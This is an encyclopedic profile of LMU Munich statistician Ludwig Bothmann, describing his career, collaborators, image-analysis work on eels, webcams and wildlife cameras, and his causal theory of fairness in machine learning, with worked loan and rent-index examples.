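# Ludwig Bothmann: statistician and fair machine learning researcher at LMU Munich

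## Career, present role and collaborators

Ludwig Bothmann is a statistician at the Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität in Munich (LMU Munich). His main subject is fair machine learning, the study of how statistical models come to treat groups of people unequally, when that is unfair, and what to do about it. For example, a bank may train a model on past customers' income, savings, occupation and gender, and on whether they repaid their loans, to predict each new applicant's probability of repaying. It then lends to everyone whose predicted probability is above, say, 80%. This is *automated decision-making*, in which a person is treated on the basis of a model's prediction. In this example, gender is a *protected attribute*, a characteristic that by law or social convention must not count against anyone.

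If a bank's model approves 70% of the men who apply and 50% of the women, the gap of 20 percentage points is a *fairness metric*, a number that compares a model's predictions or errors across groups. Another metric compares how often the model turns down men and women who would have repaid. That difference could be zero even though the approval gap is 20 points. An auditor can't tell from either number what causes the approval gap, and deleting the gender column may not close it, because income and occupation carry some of the same information.

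To reason about where a gap comes from, researchers draw a *causal graph*, a diagram whose arrows show which variables they assume affect which others. One arrow might run from gender to income and another from income to repayment. In that graph, the unequal treatment began when employers paid women less, before they applied for a loan. Another arrow might run directly from gender to repayment. Because the arrows are assumptions, someone who draws them differently can reach a different conclusion about the same bank.

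Most work in fair machine learning defines metrics and then looks for methods that make a model score low on them. *What Is Fairness?* (2025), by Bothmann, Peters and Bischl, criticizes researchers who do this for rarely discussing what fairness is. Much of Bothmann's research since 2022 starts from that question and uses causal graphs to answer it.

### Training and early career

Bothmann's first research was in brain imaging. He took a Diplom, an older German degree roughly equivalent to a master's, in statistics at LMU. His 2012 diploma thesis, held in LMU's online library, combines functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, with electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp. It concerns statistical models in which the effect of a stimulus, as measured by fMRI, depends on the EEG. He was later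 second author, after Stefanie Kalus, on a paper in *Human Brain Mapping* about a related problem, activation effects that change over time.

He stayed at LMU for his doctorate and worked under Göran Kauermann at the Chair of Applied Statistics in Social Sciences, Economics and Business. His dissertation, *Efficient statistical analysis of video and image data*, covers two projects, one on recognising fish in underwater sonar videos and one on dating the change of seasons from webcam pictures. Bothmann submitted it on 12 July 2016 and defended it on 27 September, with Kauermann as first referee and Roland Langrock as second.

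Bothmann then moved to industry. On his university page, *Ludwig Bothmann*, he writes that he spent nearly three years as data scientist and data science lead at an insurance company, which he does not name, and took projects there "from first idea to production". He kept teaching at the university between his doctorate and his return. He taught courses in the programming language R for students minoring in statistics and, in the winter of 2019/20, a course on machine learning and deep learning in Python called "Data Science in Practice". In February 2020 he spoke at the German Data Science Days, held at LMU, on how companies can get business value out of image data with deep learning.

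In August 2020 Bothmann joined the Chair of Statistical Learning and Data Science, which Bernd Bischl heads. In February 2022 he gave a guest lecture on artificial intelligence in criminal prosecution, in the law faculty's series on cybercrime. He gave his first talk with fairness in its title that September, at a workshop on machine learning in official statistics. He lists 17 talks and posters from then until June 2026, 14 of them about fairness. The other three are about image classification and neural networks, which are much closer to the subject of his doctorate.

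### Present posts

Bothmann is a postdoctoral researcher in Bischl's chair, where he leads the group on Causal and Fair Machine Learning. According to LMU Munich's *Causal and Fair Machine Learning*, the group studies fairness, "especially with a causal focus", and related topics in causal statistics. These include heterogeneous treatment effects, or how much the effect of a drug or a training course differs from person to person. They also include counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to be different for a model to give another result, such as that an applicant would have got a loan with 300 euros more income a month. The group also works on applications in the social sciences and econometrics, and runs a journal club on new papers about causality and fairness that outsiders may join.

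In March 2026 the group had, besides Bothmann, one other postdoctoral researcher (Matthias Aßenmacher), three doctoral students at the chair, two external doctoral students and four master's students. Of the external doctoral students, Stefanie Urchs studies gender bias in search engines and ChatGPT, and Martin Surner works with Bothmann on making neural networks more robust.

Bothmann is also a junior member of the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), a joint research centre of LMU and the Technical University of Munich. The centre has around 60 professors and more than 330 junior researchers, according to Albrecht in *Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML)*. Bavaria's €5.5 billion investment programme, the Hightech Agenda, includes professorships in AI, and nearly one in three of the centre's professors takes part in that scheme. MCML funds at least one of the doctoral students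 in Bothmann's group, and he is a founding member of its Machine Learning Consulting Unit.

None of this seems to have changed during 2026. LMU Munich's page *Dr. Ludwig Bothmann* still listed him among the statistics department's staff in August, and his course for the winter semester of 2026/27 is on supervised learning, the kind of machine learning in which a model learns from examples with known answers.

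### Collaborators

Bothmann's papers on fairness draw on statistics, law, philosophy and the methods medical researchers use to work out cause and effect. He has written them with people from those fields.

Bernd Bischl, Professor of Statistical Learning and Data Science at LMU and a director of MCML, is Bothmann's most frequent co-author. They have written papers together on fairness, teaching, model explanation and uncertainty. In his separate research on fairness, Bischl co-wrote *Can Fairness be Automated?* (2024), on whether software that builds models automatically can take fairness into account, and a 2022 paper with Susanne Dandl and Florian Pfisterer on counterfactual fairness, the idea that a decision should stay the same if the person's protected attribute were different.

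Bothmann works with Kristina Peters on questions of law and philosophy. They have been in contact since at least 2022, when his text on AI in criminal prosecution appeared in *Cyberkriminalität*, a volume she edited. In 2024 they published a German article that reconstructs the philosophical concept of fairness and applies it to official rent indexes, the tables of customary local rents that German cities compile. In 2025 they published a book chapter, whose title refers to bridging philosophy and machine learning, and *What Is Fairness?*, written with Bischl. A statistician could hardly have written the conceptual part of these papers alone, because data can't be used to estimate whether two people count as equal for the purposes of a decision.

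Michael Schomaker is Professor of Biostatistics at LMU. According to MCML's *Research Group Michael Schomaker*, his research is largely about the proper use of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to recover causes and effects from data. He is interested in imperfect databases that follow the same people over time without an experiment, and in interventions that come in degrees, like a dose, rather than as a yes or no. A biostatistician with hospital records but no trial wants to know how a patient would have fared on another drug. The corresponding fairness question in the loan example is what an applicant's income would be if gender had no effect on it. Both questions are about a situation that nobody observed, and both depend on a causal graph that the data alone cannot fully confirm. In 2023 Schomaker, Dandl and Bothmann published a method for the fairness question.

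Susanne Dandl studied statistics at LMU from her bachelor's degree onwards and received her doctorate there in December 2023, according to her speaker profile for useR! 2024, a conference for users of R. She belonged to Bothmann's group and has since moved to the University of Zurich. Her own papers are about heterogeneous treatment effects, especially estimating them with random forests, which are models that average over many decision trees. She and Bothmann have five joint publications from 2023 to 2026, two on fairness and three on making models easier to interpret. They continued to collaborate after her move, and she is the last-named author of *Privilege Scores*, which Bothmann presented in Montreal in June 2026 at FAccT, the Association for Computing Machinery's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

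All five names appear together once, on *Causal Fair Machine Learning*, the abstract of a talk that Bothmann gave in July 2024 at a meeting on statistical computing in Bavaria. The abstract goes from the philosophical definition through the causal method to experiments on simulated and real data, so it shows roughly how the disciplines fit together.

Of the doctoral students, Philip Boustani works on the subject closest to Bothmann's own. He earned a bachelor's degree in economics at Mannheim and a master's in statistics at Geneva, spending part of the master's at ETH Zurich, and joined the chair in October 2024. He works on fairness, causal inference and causal discovery, which means trying to infer a causal graph from data instead of drawing it from prior knowledge. Boustani explains in *Philip A. Boustani* that Bischl supervises his doctorate, Bothmann leads the group where he does his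 research, and MCML funds it. Boustani is second author of *Privilege Scores*.

Simon Rittel has also written on causal discovery, in a 2025 paper with Sebastian Tschiatschek about the limits of methods that spread probability over many possible graphs. He has published two papers on fairness with Bothmann. In the first, from 2025, they and lead author Charlotte Leininger, then a master's student in the group, argue that a causal treatment of the data can overcome supposed trade-offs in fairness. The second, *Attacking Counterfactually Fair Transformations* (2026), is more critical. These transformations alter data so that a model trained on them will be fair, and according to the subtitle, attacking them brings higher accuracy "at the cost of individual fairness". Lisa Wimmer studies another of Bothmann's interests, predictive uncertainty, meaning how far one can trust a model's prediction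 in a given case. In 2025 she, Bischl and Bothmann examined how predictive uncertainty is affected when a model has learned a shortcut, a pattern that works in the training data for the wrong reasons. She also co-authored Bothmann's 2023 paper on classifying wildlife images.

### Teaching and media work

Bothmann has taught at LMU for longer than he has done research there. He began in the winter of 2010/11 with tutorials on estimation and testing for master's students, before he finished his own degree. During his doctorate he ran exercise classes on stochastic processes and the design of experiments, and lectured to students minoring in statistics. After he returned in 2020, he taught every semester up to the summer of 2025.

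Bothmann's teaching led to the paper *Developing Open Source Educational Resources for Machine Learning and Data Science* (2022), which appeared in the proceedings of a workshop on teaching machine learning. He was first author, and Bischl was among the six others. Open educational resources are teaching materials that anyone may use free of charge. If they are also open source, the files behind them are public, so a lecturer elsewhere can change a slide or correct an exercise. Bothmann had already spoken about the collaborative development of such materials in November 2021, to a group of biometricians discussing how to teach their subject online.

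He has appeared in the general media less often. On 7 September 2024, the public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk showed a film featuring him in the series *Gut zu wissen* ("Good to know"). Its title translates as "Too much going on in the forest? With AI on the trail of animals and people". People in Bavaria have a legal right to roam in nature, and they often come across animals there. According to MCML's *Ludwig Bothmann Is Featured in a Documentary by Bayerischer Rundfunk* (2024), the film is about whether wildlife suffers from the added stress and still has enough quiet places, which researchers study by using AI to analyse wildlife camera pictures. Bothmann appears as the expert who helps to develop the model, and he explains some of the difficulties of the analysis and some of the advantages of automating it. The German computer magazine *c't* also interviewed him for an article on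 AI and causality in issue 22 of 2024.

The research in the film is part of the AI4Wildlife project, and the University of Bayreuth reports that the crew spent several days with the researchers. Bayreuth's sport ecologists study how human activity affects ecosystems, and wildlife biologists from the Bavarian State Institute of Forestry have worked in the study area, the Veldenstein Forest north-east of Nuremberg, since 2020. According to the University of Bayreuth's *Project partners*, Bothmann answers the questions about artificial intelligence. He published a model for sorting the forest's camera images the year before the broadcast.

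## Research on images, wildlife and model explanation

In his doctorate, Bothmann tried to draw statistical conclusions from more images than people could look at. A biologist can count the eels in a sonar video, and a botanist can tell from a year of photographs when a beech came into leaf, but they can't do this around the clock at every power station or for thousands of cameras. In the thesis, Bothmann uses "efficient" to mean giving up a tiny amount of accuracy for a large reduction in computing time.

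### Fish in sonar videos

European eels, a threatened species, migrate down rivers to breed in the Sargasso Sea, and hydroelectric plants stand in their way. Plant operators in Germany must protect them, but fish passes hardly work for fish swimming downstream. Bothmann, Michael Windmann and Göran Kauermann therefore developed a program to detect approaching eels so that the operator can act. They published it in 2016 in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society, Series C*, and the thesis explains it in more detail.

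A sonar camera works in dark and muddy water. It sends out sound and turns the echoes into grey images of the river from above, in this case at ten per second. The program smooths out the noise and subtracts each pixel's average over time, which removes fixed objects such as the river bank. It deletes weak signals, groups the remaining pixels into patches and discards patches of fewer than 50 pixels. It follows a fish by linking patches with nearby centres in successive images, with extra rules for fish that cross paths.

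The program then describes each object by its size, movement and shape. It records shape as the distance from the centre to the outline in 72 directions. From training examples it learns the average outline of an eel, a trout and a piece of debris, and the three main ways each outline varies, such as the bending of a swimming eel. An eel's outline should fit the eel model best, so the program measures how far each object's outline departs from each of the three models. A random forest uses these three measures, along with five of size and four of movement, to classify the object.

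The team's 54 minutes of video showed eels and trout in net cages in a lake and debris drifting down a river. It yielded 134 eels, 414 trout and 166 pieces of debris. Across 1,000 random splits of the data, the forest misclassified an average of 3.6% of the objects it had not trained on. Most mistakes confused eels and trout. In one cross-validation, it classified 11 of the 134 eels as trout and one as debris. A 2011 laptop analysed all the video in 36 minutes, so the program was fast enough to process live video.

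These error rates are probably too low. The debris was filmed in a different place and year than the fish, and only the debris was in a current, so the classifier may have partly learned to tell a river from a lake rather than debris from fish. Bothmann advises learning a new classification rule at every power plant because currents and fish behaviour vary so much. The program also counts a fish twice if it leaves the picture and returns, and someone has to watch the video to find out how many fish it missed.

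### Seasons in webcam pictures

In *Automated processing of webcam images for phenological classification*, Bothmann, Menzel and colleagues (2017) proposed two ways to avoid most of the manual work of choosing which part of a webcam image to analyse when tracking the arrival of spring. Climate researchers use these images to study whether leaves are opening earlier in the year. They usually pick a region of the picture, calculate how green it is in each image and look for the dates when the trend in greenness changes. Someone has to draw the region by hand, because sky, buildings and evergreens would blur the signal. In the Kranzberg Forest near Freising, one person on the ground and another in a crane gondola had to match the tree crowns to the picture.

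In the semi-automatic method, a person selects a spot of 6 × 6 pixels in the crown of a deciduous tree. The program calculates how the greenness of this spot and of every other pixel in the picture changes over the year. It keeps the pixels whose greenness correlates strongly enough with that of the spot. At Kranzberg, the correlation had to be at least 0.65.

The fully automatic method works without a person pointing to an area of the image. Singular value decomposition, which summarises a large table by a few components, reduces each pixel's history over 1,441 images to 36 numbers. A clustering algorithm then groups pixels with similar numbers. The program compares each group's greenness with template curves for deciduous trees, whose greenness is low in winter, rises steeply in spring and falls in autumn. At Kranzberg, the three groups had correlations of 0.89, 0.81 and 0.96 with their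 best-fitting templates, and the group with the 0.96 correlation was the deciduous trees.

The expert's hand-drawn region and both new methods gave 15 April as the start of the 2014 growing season. Their dates for the greenness peak and the start and end of autumn colouring differed by no more than 0.3 days. The comparison covers only one camera in one year, and it tests the methods against the expert's region, not against direct observations of the leaves.

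The team then tried the automatic method on 13,988 public webcams, and the run took 23 days on 16 processor cores. Only 9,299 of the webcams had enough images to compare with the templates. Some cameras had turned during the year, and others showed night scenes because the program selected images by Greenwich time. The run showed that the computation is feasible, but Bothmann and colleagues left the season dates for these webcams to later work, so it did not establish whether the seasons are shifting.

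### Choosing which wildlife pictures to label

Annette Menzel, an ecoclimatologist and co-author of the webcam paper, also worked on Bothmann's first study of camera traps, the motion-activated cameras that biologists leave in forests. Greenness is easy to calculate, but no similarly simple measure distinguishes a roe deer from a red deer. A neural network has to learn the difference from pictures labelled by people, and projects with few cameras rarely have enough labelled pictures.

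Bothmann, Wimmer and colleagues (2023), in *Automated wildlife image classification*, used *active learning* to classify wildlife images, with the model's uncertainty determining which images a person labels next. A detector first finds the animal in each picture. The network then gives a probability *p* for each species, and the program calculates the entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is high when the probabilities are spread out. Suppose the probabilities for roe deer, red deer and wild boar are 98%, 1% and 1% in one picture, and 40%, 35% and 25% in another. With natural logarithms, the entropies are 0.11 and 1.08. A label for the first picture would improve the network little, so the expert labels the second. The network trains again with the new labels, and the cycle repeats.

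A network that does well on images from the cameras it was trained on may still do badly on images from a new one. *A deep active learning system for species identification and counting* (2019), which describes an earlier system of this kind, warns that networks overfit to the background at particular cameras, so even projects with labelled pictures from similar ecosystems have struggled to use them. With active learning, the 2019 system matched the best accuracy then reached on a collection of 3.2 million images using as few as 14,100 labels, which cut manual labelling by over 99.5%. Projects with few cameras have far fewer images to choose from, so they may save a smaller share.

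### From species to populations

Biologists who manage a deer population need to know its mix of ages and sexes as well as its species, for example to set hunting quotas. In *Beyond Off-the-Shelf Models*, Chemery, Edelhoff and Bothmann (2026) built a tool that lets ecologists train their own small classifiers for traits such as age and sex. The user labels animals through drop-down menus, sets the training options in one text file and then reviews the pictures the model got wrong. They tested the tool on 3,392 pictures of red deer from the Veldenstein Forest, keeping only the roughly 17% of detections with the highest confidence scores.

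For sex, the classifier was right 92.5% of the time on average over 22 runs, leaving out the 31% of cases in which it was unsure. The abstract gives 96.15% for the best model. For age, the average was 90.68%, leaving out 43% of cases, but the averages give no evidence that the model can recognise a young deer. The paper also gives a precision of 82.22%, which is the share of predictions for a class that are correct, averaged over the age classes and weighted by their size. If 90.68% of the remaining deer were adults, a classifier that called every one of them an adult would get exactly these two figures, because its precision would be the square of its accuracy. It would also get the same F1-score, the third score in the results.

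Chemery and colleagues mention two difficulties that may contribute. Adults far outnumber young deer in the data, and the program crops each picture to a single animal, while biologists often judge a deer's age by the others nearby. Some pictures are also so dark or close up that even experts mislabel them.

Estimating how many animals live in a forest takes several more steps. Cameras miss more animals at greater distances, so ecologists measure the distance to each recorded animal and work out how quickly detection falls off. They use this to calculate the area the camera effectively covers, then combine that area with the counts to estimate density. Software can now estimate the distances from single pictures. In *A semi-automated camera trap distance sampling approach*, by another group, the semi-automated method gave densities that did not differ significantly from those of the manual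 method, although its distance errors grew beyond about four metres.

In *Distance-Based Population Density Estimates From Camera Traps*, Garthen, Mudragada and colleagues (2026), with Bothmann as last author, tested how much density estimates depend on the settings of such a pipeline. They used a year of data from 110 cameras in 94 square kilometres of Central European forest. Varying the settings changed the density estimate by 200%, twice as much as density varied across the study area. Influential settings included how the software samples depth, how confident the detector must be to count an animal, and the interval between camera triggers. Two teams could therefore report very different populations for the same forest without either making a mistake. Garthen and colleagues recommend common standards and that each project test how sensitive its estimate is to these settings.

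### Explaining a single prediction

*Interpretable Regional Descriptors* (Dandl, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2023), which Bothmann co-wrote, proposed explaining a model's prediction by describing how far a person's details could change without changing the prediction. For example, if a bank's model rates a loan applicant as a moderate risk, the description is a box that gives a range for each numerical feature, such as age 19 to 22, and a list of values for each categorical feature, such as "skilled or highly skilled".

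The box must contain the applicant, and every point inside it must have a prediction within a chosen interval (a *precision* of 100%). Among these boxes, the method looks for the one with the highest *coverage*, the share of all data points that fall inside.

In an invented example with two features, the predicted risk of default, in percent, is five times the loan in thousands of euros plus its duration in months. An applicant for €4,000 over 25 months has a risk of 20 + 25 = 45%, and the bank counts 30% to 60% as moderate. One valid box is €2,000 to €6,000 and 20 to 30 months. Its lowest risk is 10 + 20 = 30% and its highest is 30 + 30 = 60%, so it can't grow in any direction without leaving the moderate range. Another valid box is €3,000 to €5,000 and 15 to 35 months. If 50 of the bank's 200 past customers fall in the first box and 40 in the second, their coverage is 25% and 20%, and the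 method ranks the first box higher.

If only the loan changes, it can go from €1,000 to €7,000 and the risk stays moderate. The box is narrower because it has to hold for every combination of loan and duration. The same happens in the paper's own example, a 22-year-old woman who wants €4,000 for a car:

| Feature | Applicant | Box (all features may change together) | Range if only this feature changes |
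|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 22 | 19–22 | 19–75 |
| Loan (€) | 4,000 | 4,000–5,389 | 2,127–8,424 |
| Duration (months) | 30 | 26–33 | 6–44 |
| Housing | rents | rents | any |
| Savings | little | any | any |
| Sex | female | either | either |

The bank can use the box to justify its decision with "even if" statements, such as "even if she had more savings, her loan would still be a moderate risk." An auditor can also use the box. If it contained only women, the model might be treating men differently, but Dandl and colleagues note that a box with both sexes in it does not show that a model is fair. To find out what would get her the loan, she would need a counterfactual explanation.

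Finding the largest box is computationally hard, so the authors adapted three existing search algorithms. Two start with a large box and shrink it, and one starts at the applicant and grows a box outward. An optional last step draws new artificial data points, trims the box where predictions leave the interval and extends it where they stay inside. In tests on six datasets with four models each, all three algorithms beat Anchors, an established method that also produces boxes, on coverage and precision, but none was best at everything. The last step improved the boxes but required about 57,000 extra calls to the model on average.

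Because the program can only check a finite number of points, a box with a measured precision of 100% may still contain exceptions. The method also ignores how features depend on one another, so a box can include combinations that rarely occur, such as a 19-year-old in a highly skilled job. The tests covered only datasets with at most 18 features.

### Feature importance and uncertainty

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024), which Bothmann wrote with lead author Ewald and four others, is about using feature importance scores to learn about the world and not just about a model. These scores describe a whole model rather than one prediction. A common way to compute one is to shuffle a feature's values and measure how much worse the model becomes. If income and occupation carry much the same information, a model that predicts repayment may rely on income alone,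 and occupation will score near zero even though it is closely related to repayment.

His 2025 workshop paper with Lisa Wimmer and Bernd Bischl, *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, deals with predictive uncertainty in models that have learned shortcuts. For example, if most of the wild boar in a set of wildlife camera training images appear beside the same tree stump, a network may learn to recognise the stump instead of the animal. It could then classify a deer beside the stump as a boar with 98% confidence. Active learning would not catch the mistake, because the prediction's entropy would be low and the picture would therefore not be sent to the expert.

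## What makes a decision fair: the work with Kristina Peters and Bernd Bischl

A bank or court that acts on a wrong prediction about a person may treat that person unfairly. In *What Is Fairness?*, Bothmann, Peters and Bischl try to state exactly when this is so. They first posted the paper in May 2022 and revised it several times before Bothmann presented it at the European Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness in Eindhoven in July 2025.

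### Equals and unequals

The argument starts from Aristotle's rule that a fair action treats equals equally and unequals unequally. Bothmann and Peters (2024), in *Fairness als Qualitätskriterium im Maschinellen Lernen* ("Fairness as a quality criterion in machine learning"), explain that Aristotle applied the rule in two ways. In *arithmetic proportionality*, differences between people don't matter. For example, a baker charges every customer the same price for the same loaf, so the treatment *t* is a constant *k*. In *geometric proportionality*, the treatment depends on what Aristotle called a person's worthiness. Bothmann, Peters and Bischl call this *task-specific merit*, the quantity a given decision should be based on. If *m* is a person's merit, then *t* = *k* × *m*.

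Suppose two people are sharing a cake. If no difference between them matters, each gets half. If the cake is a reward for work, and one worked for three hours and the other for one, they get three quarters and one quarter. If they divide it by hunger, the shares may be reversed. All three divisions follow Aristotle's rule, so the rule alone doesn't determine which is right.

Few real decisions are strictly proportional, so Bothmann, Peters and Bischl allow other links between merit and treatment. They call a treatment fair if *t* = *s*(*m*), where the *treatment function* *s* is monotonic, meaning that as merit rises, the treatment moves in only one direction or stays level. Income tax rates, for example, rise with income up to a point and then stay constant, and people generally accept this as fair even though people with different incomes above that point pay the same rate. A bank that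 lends to everyone with a chance of repaying above 80% also uses a monotonic function. A stricter version of the definition requires every difference in merit to change the treatment, so the bank might, for example, have to lower the interest rate for each additional percentage point in the chance of repaying.

To apply the formula, someone has to decide what counts as merit, how the treatment should depend on it, and whether there are protected attributes, whose influence on merit should not count. Bothmann, Peters and Bischl leave these decisions to society and the law. They limit machine learning to estimating merit as accurately as possible.

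Without answers to these questions, the definition rules out little more than inconsistency, such as refusing a loan to someone with a 90% chance of repaying while granting one to someone with an 85% chance. A bank that lends only to people with more than a 99% chance of repaying meets the definition. A bank that refuses everyone also meets it, unless the stricter version applies.

### Prediction errors

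Bothmann and Peters hold that a model can't be fair or unfair in itself, because fairness is about how people treat people. A bank could use the same prediction of 60% to refuse a loan or to offer free debt advice, and only the bank's choice is fair or unfair. This does not excuse the people who build the model, because a bad estimate of merit can lead to the wrong treatment.

Bothmann, Peters and Bischl define a person's true probability of repaying as the probability given everything about that person and their history. A model has only a few variables, such as income and occupation, and it has to estimate how these relate to repayment. Both limits introduce errors. *Individual calibration* requires the predicted probability to equal the true one for every person.

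Ordinary calibration is a much weaker requirement. Suppose a model gives 100 applicants a 75% chance of repaying, and 75 of them would repay. The model is well calibrated for the group. But if the true chance is 90% for half of them and 60% for the other half, the prediction is wrong for everyone. A bank that requires at least an 80% chance refuses all 100, including the 50 whose true chance is 90%. By the bank's own rule this is unfair to those 50, and it could happen even if all 100 applicants had the same gender and ethnicity. Bothmann, Peters and Bischl therefore argue that good predictions are necessary for fairness, although many researchers say that accuracy and fairness conflict.

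No real model achieves individual calibration, so Bothmann and Peters accept that practically every treatment based on machine learning is, strictly speaking, unfair. As a remedy, they suggest defining how large a difference between true and predicted probability society regards as unproblematic. This is hard when the decision depends on a threshold. If a loan requires a predicted probability of 80%, for example, predicting 70% for someone whose true chance is 60% changes nothing, but predicting 79% for someone whose true chance is 81% denies them the loan.

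An auditor also can't check individual calibration directly, so it makes more sense as an ideal than as a test. Each applicant either repays a loan or doesn't, so nobody observes a 90% chance. Such a chance may not even exist, since the true probability is always 0% or 100% if a person's full history determines what they will do.

### Protected attributes and the FiND world

Bothmann and Peters use COMPAS to explain protected attributes. The company Northpointe developed this software to help judges in the United States by predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. In 2016, journalists accused it of bias against Black people. Northpointe rejected the accusation, but it was using different fairness metrics from the journalists.

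Bothmann had already written about criminal justice in a chapter on AI in law enforcement for *Cyberkriminalität*, the 2022 volume by Peters, Goger and colleagues. In the terms of *What Is Fairness?*, when a court uses a program like COMPAS, the risk of reoffending takes the place of merit and the judge's decision is the treatment.

Suppose two defendants differ only in ethnicity, and ethnicity has no causal effect on reoffending. Their true risks are then the same. If the model gives them different scores and the court therefore treats them differently, the treatment is *descriptively unfair*. The model has made a mistake, and it would be the same mistake if the scores differed because of any other irrelevant feature.

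But suppose ethnicity does affect risk, perhaps as a result of historical racism. The two defendants' true risks then differ, and so do the scores an accurate model gives them. By Aristotle's rule, the court should treat them unequally. Bothmann, Peters and Bischl call this unequal treatment *normatively unfair*, because ethnicity is a protected attribute and must not affect who counts as equal to whom.

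This seems to break their original rule, since people of unequal merit must now receive equal treatment. They resolve the conflict by measuring merit in a *FiND world* ("fictitious, normatively desired"), where protected attributes have no causal effect on the outcome, either directly or through other variables. The two defendants have the same risk in that world, so they are equals and the court should treat them equally.

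The loan example shows how far this can depart from the real world. Suppose an applicant's chance of repaying, in percent, is 20 plus one fiftieth of their monthly income in euros. Anna and Ben both earn €2,900, so each has a 20 + 58 = 78% chance of repaying, and the bank refuses both. Suppose also that employers pay women €400 a month less than men purely because of their gender. Without this gap, Anna would earn €3,300 and have an 86% chance of repaying, while Ben's chance would stay at 78%. By this reasoning, the bank should lend to Anna and refuse Ben, although they earn the same.

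Two people who "differ only in a protected attribute" can therefore also differ in what that attribute has caused. Anna's equal is a man who earns €3,300, because he differs from her only in gender and its effects.

### The difference from counterfactual fairness

Matt Kusner and colleagues had proposed another causal definition, counterfactual fairness, in 2017. It requires a decision to stay the same if the person's group were different, so an auditor imagines Anna as a man in the world as it is, where employers pay men more. As a man, Anna would earn €3,300 and get the loan she was denied, so the decision is unfair under this definition.

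In the FiND world Anna is still a woman, but employers behave differently. Both thought experiments give her an income of €3,300 in this example. Counterfactual fairness tests only whether a decision would stay the same, so a bank that refused everyone would pass. The FiND world is used to determine Anna's merit, which is 86%. Once society has chosen the treatment function, in this case lending above 80%, she should get the loan.

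The FiND world also requires choosing a baseline for pay, which the counterfactual test does not. Employers could remove gender's effect on pay by raising women's pay, lowering men's, or setting both somewhere in between. The table adds Carl, who earns €3,300, and shows each person's chance of repaying under three such baselines.

| Baseline | Anna (earns €2,900) | Ben (earns €2,900) | Carl (earns €3,300) |
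|---|---|---|---|
| Men's pay | 86%, loan | 78%, no loan | 86%, loan |
| Halfway | 82%, loan | 74%, no loan | 82%, loan |
| Women's pay | 78%, no loan | 70%, no loan | 78%, no loan |

Anna ranks equal to Carl and above Ben in every row. If the bank has a fixed number of loans to give out, the baseline doesn't affect who gets one. If it uses a fixed threshold, the baseline determines whether Anna gets her loan. When Bothmann and his co-authors estimate the FiND world in practice, they pick one group as the reference.

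### Which features may count in a rent index

In their 2024 article, Bothmann and Peters apply these ideas to a German legal problem. A landlord who wants to raise a sitting tenant's rent can justify the increase by citing the customary local rent, which many cities estimate with a regression model. Under the Civil Code, only a flat's type, size, equipment, condition and location count, including its energy efficiency. Other factors also affect rents. For example, long-standing tenants tend to pay less.

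A federal regulation in force since July 2022 allows statisticians to use such "extra-legal" features when choosing a model. According to the government's explanatory notes, they must not consider these features "directly" when working out the comparative rent for a particular flat, but the notes don't define "directly".

Bothmann and Peters treat the extra-legal features as protected attributes. Leaving them out of the model, which researchers call *fairness through unawareness*, fails because other features act as proxies for them. In Munich's data, a new floor is closely correlated with length of tenancy, so a model without length of tenancy greatly overestimates the value of a new floor.

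Sometimes a model even needs the protected attribute to be fair. In an example by Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do people of one ethnic group, who drive no worse than anyone else. An insurer that ignores ethnicity charges all owners of red cars more, including careful drivers from that group. A model that includes ethnicity can separate the two reasons for owning a red car.

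Göran Kauermann and Michael Windmann, Bothmann's co-authors on the eel project, had proposed a different solution for rent indexes in 2023. They fit the model with all the features, but when they calculate the rent for a flat, they replace the actual length of tenancy with a length predicted from the lawful features, a step called imputation.

Suppose the rent per square metre is €12, plus €1 for a new floor, minus €0.20 for each year of the tenancy. The average tenancy is 4 years in flats with a new floor and 12 years in the others. With imputation, a flat with a new floor gets €1 for the floor and another €1.60 (8 × €0.20) because its tenant has probably lived there for eight fewer years. The table compares this with three other methods. The last column gives the share of the variation in Munich's rents that each method explained, using all the extra-legal features.

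| Treatment of extra-legal features | Value of a new floor in the example | Variation explained in Munich |
|---|---|---|
| Use the actual values (unlawful) | €1.00 | 53% |
| Leave them out | €2.60 | 39% |
| Use the average over all flats | €1.00 | 20% |
| Predict them from lawful features | €2.60 | 47% |

Bothmann and Peters conclude that Kauermann and Windmann's method is lawful, because the calculation never uses the flat's actual length of tenancy, and that it predicts better than the other lawful methods. But it still uses the length of tenancy indirectly. They compare it to a bank that is not allowed to use gender and so predicts each applicant's gender from other data. If the data show that an applicant has been pregnant, the bank can discriminate against her as effectively as if it had used her gender.

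In the example, leaving out length of tenancy and predicting it both give €2.60. The two methods always produce identical rents if all the models are linear and statisticians fit them to the same flats by least squares, as in the article's formulas. The difference between 39% and 47% in Munich must therefore have another source, such as the use of non-linear models to predict yes-or-no features. The equivalence also means that the advantage of imputation over leaving the features out is less general than the article suggests.

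Bothmann and Peters propose a causal method for lawmakers who want to exclude indirect use as well. Statisticians would draw up a causal model of the rental market, use it to convert the data to what they would be in a world where the extra-legal features have no effect on rent, and fit the rent model to the converted data. Bothmann and Peters say this is much more work, and they leave the choice to the legislature. The method may also conflict with the existing regulation, because a statistician has to know how long a flat's tenant has lived there to convert the flat's features, and a court could regard that as direct use.

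### Which effects to remove, and who decides

Gender can affect income in several ways. Employers may pay women less for the same work, and women may more often work part-time. Someone could reasonably think a bank should correct for unequal pay but not for working hours. *Path-specific* methods allow this, because they remove a protected attribute's effect only along the arrows in the causal graph that people consider unfair.

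The 2024 version of *What Is Fairness?* removes the effects of protected attributes along every path, though Bothmann, Peters and Bischl acknowledge that norms may change. The abstract of the 2025 version also describes a world in which protected attributes "have no causal effects", with no exceptions. In *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions* (2023), Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker also delete all arrows that form paths from the protected attribute to the outcome.

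This can go too far, for example in the rent index. Landlords often renovate between tenancies, so a tenant of 20 years is likely to have an old floor. If a statistician removes every effect of length of tenancy, the index will treat the flat as if its floor were newer, and the comparative rent will rise. Yet under the Civil Code, a flat's equipment and condition should count. A FiND world that fitted the law would have to keep the arrow from length of tenancy to the floor. Since Bothmann, Peters and Bischl define this world by what society wants, they could allow such an exception without giving up the idea.

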